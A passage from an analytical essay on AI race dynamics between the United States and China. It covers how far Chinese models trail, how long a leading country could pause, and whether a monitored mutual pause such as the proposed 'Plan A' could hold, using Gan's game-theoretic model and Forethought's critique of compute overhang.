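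A lead lets a country be careful, much as a longer catch-up time allows a longer pause in Gan's model. When the race is fully decisive and both countries know each other's capability, the leader's precautions depend on its lead just as in the earlier model. The rival sacrifices even more safety to stay close, taking only a tenth of the leader's precautions when enmity is 0.9.

Knowing the size of the gap can raise or lower the danger. Countries have less reason to compete if they learn they are far apart, but they may abandon precautions to win if they learn they are close. In one set of simulations with high enmity, public knowledge of both countries' capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is quite decisive. Private knowledge becomes safer once a performance advantage of 0.1, on a scale where capability runs from 0 to 1.44, gives a country more than about a 65 percent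 chance of winning.

The missile race of the 1950s shows how a false estimate of a rival's lead can encourage haste. Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In response, the United States rapidly built more missiles. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race.

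They also examine what happens when the loser's precautions affect the risk of disaster. Suppose that neither country knows anyone's capability, the race is fully decisive, enmity is 0.9 and capability again runs up to 1.44. The formula gives a 20 percent risk if only the winner's precautions matter, and 56 percent if the winner's and loser's matter equally. In the second case, each country's precautions do less to protect its own success and more to protect its rival's, so both countries take fewer of them. Risk is also higher in Gan's case in which the rival's danger continues, but there the increase comes from exposure to a second source of danger, with no change in how carefully anyone behaves.

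A rival's decision to use a risky technology may also depend on how far behind it is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower that is not very capable, or is only moderately hostile to the leader, uses such a technology only if it catches up. A pause that let such a follower catch up could remove a reason for restraint. In Gan's model, by contrast, the follower becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability, whether or not it has caught up.

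### How far the followers trail

How long the leading country can pause depends on the size of its lead and on how much of its rival's progress comes from diffusion. Researchers have measured only the lead, and only while the leader kept advancing.

On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, US developers built every frontier model from 2023 to December 2025. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The AI Futures Project's range of four to eight months covers the average but not the widest gaps.

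Evidence from 2026 mostly concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimate that these models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from January to late May. For instance, in Epoch AI's data, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored slightly below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. An October 2025 estimate of the gap was three months.

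A larger Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, followed in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compares it with US models on 35 benchmarks, using results that Moonshot published. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but beat Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12. These results suggest a small gap between Chinese and US models, although Moonshot may have chosen benchmarks that favor its own model.

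The next table applies Gan's simple formula to the smallest, average and largest gaps that Epoch AI found between the two countries.

| Lead | No progress from diffusion | Half from diffusion | 80% from diffusion | 90% from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 5.5 months | 8 months | 10 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 10 months | 14 months | 18 months |
| 14 months | 14 months | 19 months | 28 months | 36 months |

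The longest times are probably too long, because the formula holds the speed of the follower's own research constant. But the table shows that uncertainty about diffusion matters as much as uncertainty about the lead. With a seven-month lead, the leader might be able to pause for seven months or for well over a year, depending on diffusion.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. With so little computing power, these two companies would struggle to stay within months of the frontier through their own research alone, so they probably rely heavily on other developers' ideas.

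By the same comparison, Gan may underestimate the pace of the follower's own research. Under his square-root rule, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power could do research at about 32 percent of the leader's pace, rather than 13 percent. It would then close a six-month lead in eight or nine months instead of 12. China as a whole has more computing power than these two companies, so the time would be even shorter if its developers pooled their work.

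In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) finds that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' code and weights, and that this openness helps them work close to the frontier despite limited computing power. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. In Gan's model, the follower learns only from the leader, so it runs out of ideas to absorb when the leader pauses. If followers also learned from one another, they would keep finding new ideas, and a paused leader would lose its advantage sooner.

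Benchmarks may also misstate the gap because they compare only released models, and developers in either country may have stronger unreleased ones. In written testimony to a US House committee, Chan puts the Chinese lag at "several months or more" and says American models keep a clear overall lead. He adds that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout industry, science and public services and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. If this is right, China might not race at full speed through an American pause, and Gan's figures overstate the danger from its program. The AI Futures Project likewise thinks China might follow a US slowdown, because China also wants AI development to proceed safely.

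## A pause by both countries and how long it can hold

In Gan's scenario, a leading country that pauses alone has about a year before its rival overtakes it. Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would most likely not prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the time to establish a more durable policy, such as an agreement with China. If both countries stop, neither falls behind, so the pause can last longer, but each has to find out whether the other has really stopped in time to respond.

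### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for such an agreement is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. The forecasters recommend the plan but do not predict that it will happen. In their scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. The two countries raise the permitted level of capability together, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Without the agreement, the forecasters put the arrival of superintelligence in 2030.

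Each country declares its chips and lets the other inspect its data centers, and all AI research becomes public. During the pause, the expert-level systems work on alignment under close guard.

In *Introducing Plan A*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, argues that the pause should not last much longer. He thinks the greatest danger of going slowly is that the agreement falls apart. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years. Inspectors might also miss about 1.5 percent of existing chips, and the forecasters calculate that a secret project could use these to reach a decisive lead in somewhat more than a decade. Alexander also argues against waiting many decades because of background risk and because training a dangerous system takes less and less computing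 power.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the forecasters see a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. Individual authors give Plan A only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. In November 2026, President Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that China's record of the meeting adds little detail.

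The plan also creates a very large compute overhang, because it holds back progress in methods but lets the stock of chips grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The forecasters estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that if the agreement collapsed, an explosion that would have taken a year without the plan would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, the same chips would speed up research less, by factors of 10 and 100, but a year's progress would still take only about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040.

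To deter violations, each country under the plan keeps the ability to destroy or switch off the other's data centers if the other breaks the agreement.

### What a mutual pause achieves

Gan calculates the effect of a pause that both countries observe. The pause begins at the start of the takeoff period, when AI has just automated software engineering. Plan A's pause comes later, near the top of the capability range, where Gan's state hazard is far higher.

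If both countries race, the global risk of catastrophe is 80 percent. The table shows how much of it remains after a mutual pause, assuming the first country to finish the takeoff ends the danger everywhere. In the last column, the agreement also requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader.

| Length of mutual pause | Global risk | Global risk with matched safety research |
|---|---|---|
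| 12 months | 27% | 21% |
| 24 months | 7% | 4% |
| 36 months | 2.3% | 1.6% |

A one-year mutual pause is hardly better than a one-year pause by the leader alone, which leaves a 29 percent risk. The agreement lowers risk mainly by allowing the pause to continue into a second and third year. A fourth year reduces the risk only from 2.3 to 1.5 percent.

These low figures hold only if safety research stays extremely productive. Gan assumes that research removes 17 percent of the leader's remaining hazard each month, which adds up to 99.9 percent over three years. This assumption leaves out the diminishing returns that Bostrom expects.

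The figures depend just as heavily on whether the follower must still complete its own takeoff after the leader finishes. If it must, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79 percent risk instead of 7 percent, compared with 99 percent when both countries race. A pause also reduces risk less when takeoff is slower. If takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed, the risk is 26 percent with a 24-month pause and 10 percent with a 36-month pause. Almost 9 of those 10 percentage points come from the follower, whose safety research is slower. If its research matched the leader's pace, the total would fall to 1.5 percent.

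### The temptation to advance secretly

To ask whether governments would keep such an agreement, Gan turns to a game between the two countries. Each values survival at 1 and full strategic control, roughly the dominance that comes with a decisive lead in AI, at another 4. Its payoff is

chance of survival × (1 + 4 × share of control) − cost.

| Outcome for one country | Risk of catastrophe | Its share of control | Cost | Payoff |
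|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 10% | Half | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances secretly and its rival does not respond | 20% | All | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries advance | 40% | Half | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 20% | None | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Gan invented all the inputs to this table and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control.

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. If the rival pauses, a country gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If the rival advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Both therefore race and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer the 2.5 from a mutual pause.

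Monitoring can change this. Suppose that inspectors would discover a secret program at an average rate of m times a month, and that a country has w months to respond before its rival's secret advance becomes decisive. If the discovery comes in time, the country restarts its own program, and the cheater gets only the 1.0 from a race. The chance that nobody discovers the cheating in time is e^(−mw), so cheating does not pay if

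e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0.

This requires m × w to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383.

A monitored pause must also leave each country no worse off than a race. Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, where 27 is another invented number. Before subtracting that loss, a country gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, so it will accept monitoring only if 27m is at most 1.5, which limits m to 0.0556. Gan calls cooperation supportable when both conditions can hold, which requires a response time of at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.9 months.

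At the start of the pause, the leader has 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the follower. An m of 0.032, or one discovery every 31 months on average, is enough to deter such an advance. This deterrence is quite weak, because a follower that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of escaping discovery in time. Even if the countries spent their entire gain from cooperation on monitoring, that chance would still be about 51 percent. The agreement relies on governments weighing the odds as they do in Gan's model, and a government that likes to gamble might cheat.

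Meeting both conditions does not guarantee cooperation either. If each country expects the other to advance, both will still race.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

During the pause, the gap in capability between the countries stays the same, but their stocks of chips keep growing. A secret program launched later therefore starts with more computing power and needs less time to reach the halted leader. In Gan's simulation, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. This time falls more slowly than computing power grows because extra chips do not help the follower absorb the leader's ideas faster.

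With less time to respond, the countries need more monitoring to make cheating unprofitable. At month 18, each country's payoff after paying for that monitoring is 1.04, compared with 1.0 from a race. The catch-up time passes 6.9 months at month 18.9, after which at least one condition fails. By month 24, enough monitoring to deter cheating would reduce each country's payoff to 0.70, so both would refuse to pay for it.

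Gan makes the strong assumption that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower passes it. If the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited out the full 36 months of the agreement, the follower would pass the halted leader, but the leader would still finish the takeoff first, in month 39.6. A follower that cared only about finishing first would gain nothing decisive by cheating. The game applies when a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it to disarm its rival.

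### What moves the date

Modest changes to the inputs can move the month 18.9 result by a year or prevent an agreement.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
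| The agreement requires matched safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's pace instead of 13% | 8.0 |
| The follower's own research runs at 42% of the leader's pace | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind | Never |
| The countries are equal, and a one-year lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never |

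In a 36-month pause, secret programs effectively stop being a problem after month 31.8, because the scheduled restart would come before one could catch up.

Matched safety research makes cooperation safer. In Gan's takeoff model, it removes about a third of the risk that remains after a 36-month pause. The same cut lowers the game's invented 10 percent risk to 6.8 percent and raises the value of a mutual pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, and the countries are willing to spend more on monitoring, so they need only 5.4 months to respond instead of 6.9. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

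Closer rivals have less time to respond. A follower that relies on its own research doesn't slow down as it approaches the leader, and growing computing power speeds up all of its work. The follower's pace in Gan's main example may be too low to represent the United States and China. If the follower moved at 32 percent of the leader's pace, as estimated for a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power, the date would fall between months 2.5 and 8. Cheaper monitoring matters most for close rivals. If monitoring cost half as much, even a follower with as much computing power as the leader could enter an agreement, because the leader would need 3.4 months to respond and would have 4.4.

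The date also depends on the expected result of a race. If the leader would win 55 percent of strategic control instead of 50 percent, the follower gains less from a mutual pause without a race and more from cheating, and the date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

### With the scenario's own risks

The risks in the game are lower than those in Gan's takeoff model, where the risk is 2.3 percent for a 36-month mutual pause and 80 percent for a race. Cooperation is harder with Gan's figures because the threat to restart is no longer believable. A race would be worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2 to each country, so a leader that discovered cheating would do at least as well by continuing to wait, however dangerous the follower's program was. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it from cheating.

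Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and after 6.1 months the leader would be willing to restart. Cooperation can hold from then until month 10.4, but the countries would have to get through the first six months with no working deterrent.

Lower danger creates a different problem, because a mutual pause then prevents much less harm and the countries will pay less for monitoring. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25 percent risk in the leading country, a race between the two countries carries 28 percent. The leader would restart at once if it discovered cheating, but the countries can sustain cooperation only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. An agreement in this game therefore requires a race dangerous enough that both countries want to avoid it, but not so dangerous that neither would ever resume it.

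Forethought has a similar doubt about Plan A's threat to destroy data centers. To keep a cheater from rebuilding quickly, the other country would also have to destroy the cheater's chip factories and robots, and it would expect the same in return, so both countries would lose most of their physical economies. A government that discovered cheating might prefer to race instead, and a few days of hesitation could be enough for the cheater to win.

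### If the agreement ends early

In Gan's model, a pause that ends early can still greatly reduce the risk, because the countries keep what they have learned about safety. If they planned a 36-month pause but openly abandoned it after 12 months, the risk would be 27 percent, the same as after a planned one-year pause. Those 12 months would remove 53 of the 78 percentage points that the full pause would.

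Plan A could end much worse because of its overhang, the chips that accumulate while the plan is in force. Forethought argues that the harm depends on how dangerous AI development would have been without the plan. If an intelligence explosion was already 99 percent likely to cause extinction, making it 100 times faster would add little risk. If limited computing power would have prevented an explosion and the risk was only 10 percent, the accumulated chips could add far more.

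Suppose the agreement has a 48 percent chance of failing, as the forecasters estimate, and would remove four-fifths of the original risk (an invented figure) if it holds. The plan then lowers overall risk unless its failure makes catastrophe more than about 1.9 times as likely as it would be without the plan. Someone who puts the original risk at 75 percent should therefore favor the plan even if its failure would make catastrophe certain. If the original risk is 10 percent, the plan increases overall risk when its failure would raise the danger above about 19 percent.

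The overhang also makes failure more likely, since a secret program could succeed before anyone could respond. If an intelligence explosion takes two weeks, as in Forethought's calculation for 2033, inspectors would need to discover cheating at a rate of about 0.8 times a month under Gan's payoffs. That is about 14 times as much monitoring as either country would pay for in the example. Chips accumulate more slowly in the plan from 2034 onward, by 1.3-fold to twofold a year compared with Gan's fourfold, but by then very little time to respond would remain.

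Governments could avoid most of this overhang by limiting the supply of chips and letting methods improve slowly instead. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the plan, one participant estimated that heavy limits on chips alone could often gain 15 to 30 years. Forethought leans toward starting this way but sees two drawbacks. Large models whose reasoning people can read are probably safer than smaller models with more advanced methods, and better methods can leak to secret projects, while chips cannot. Forethought favors starting with chip limits mainly because governments could relax them later if they proved to be a mistake, whereas few governments would agree to destroy data centers and factories they had already built.
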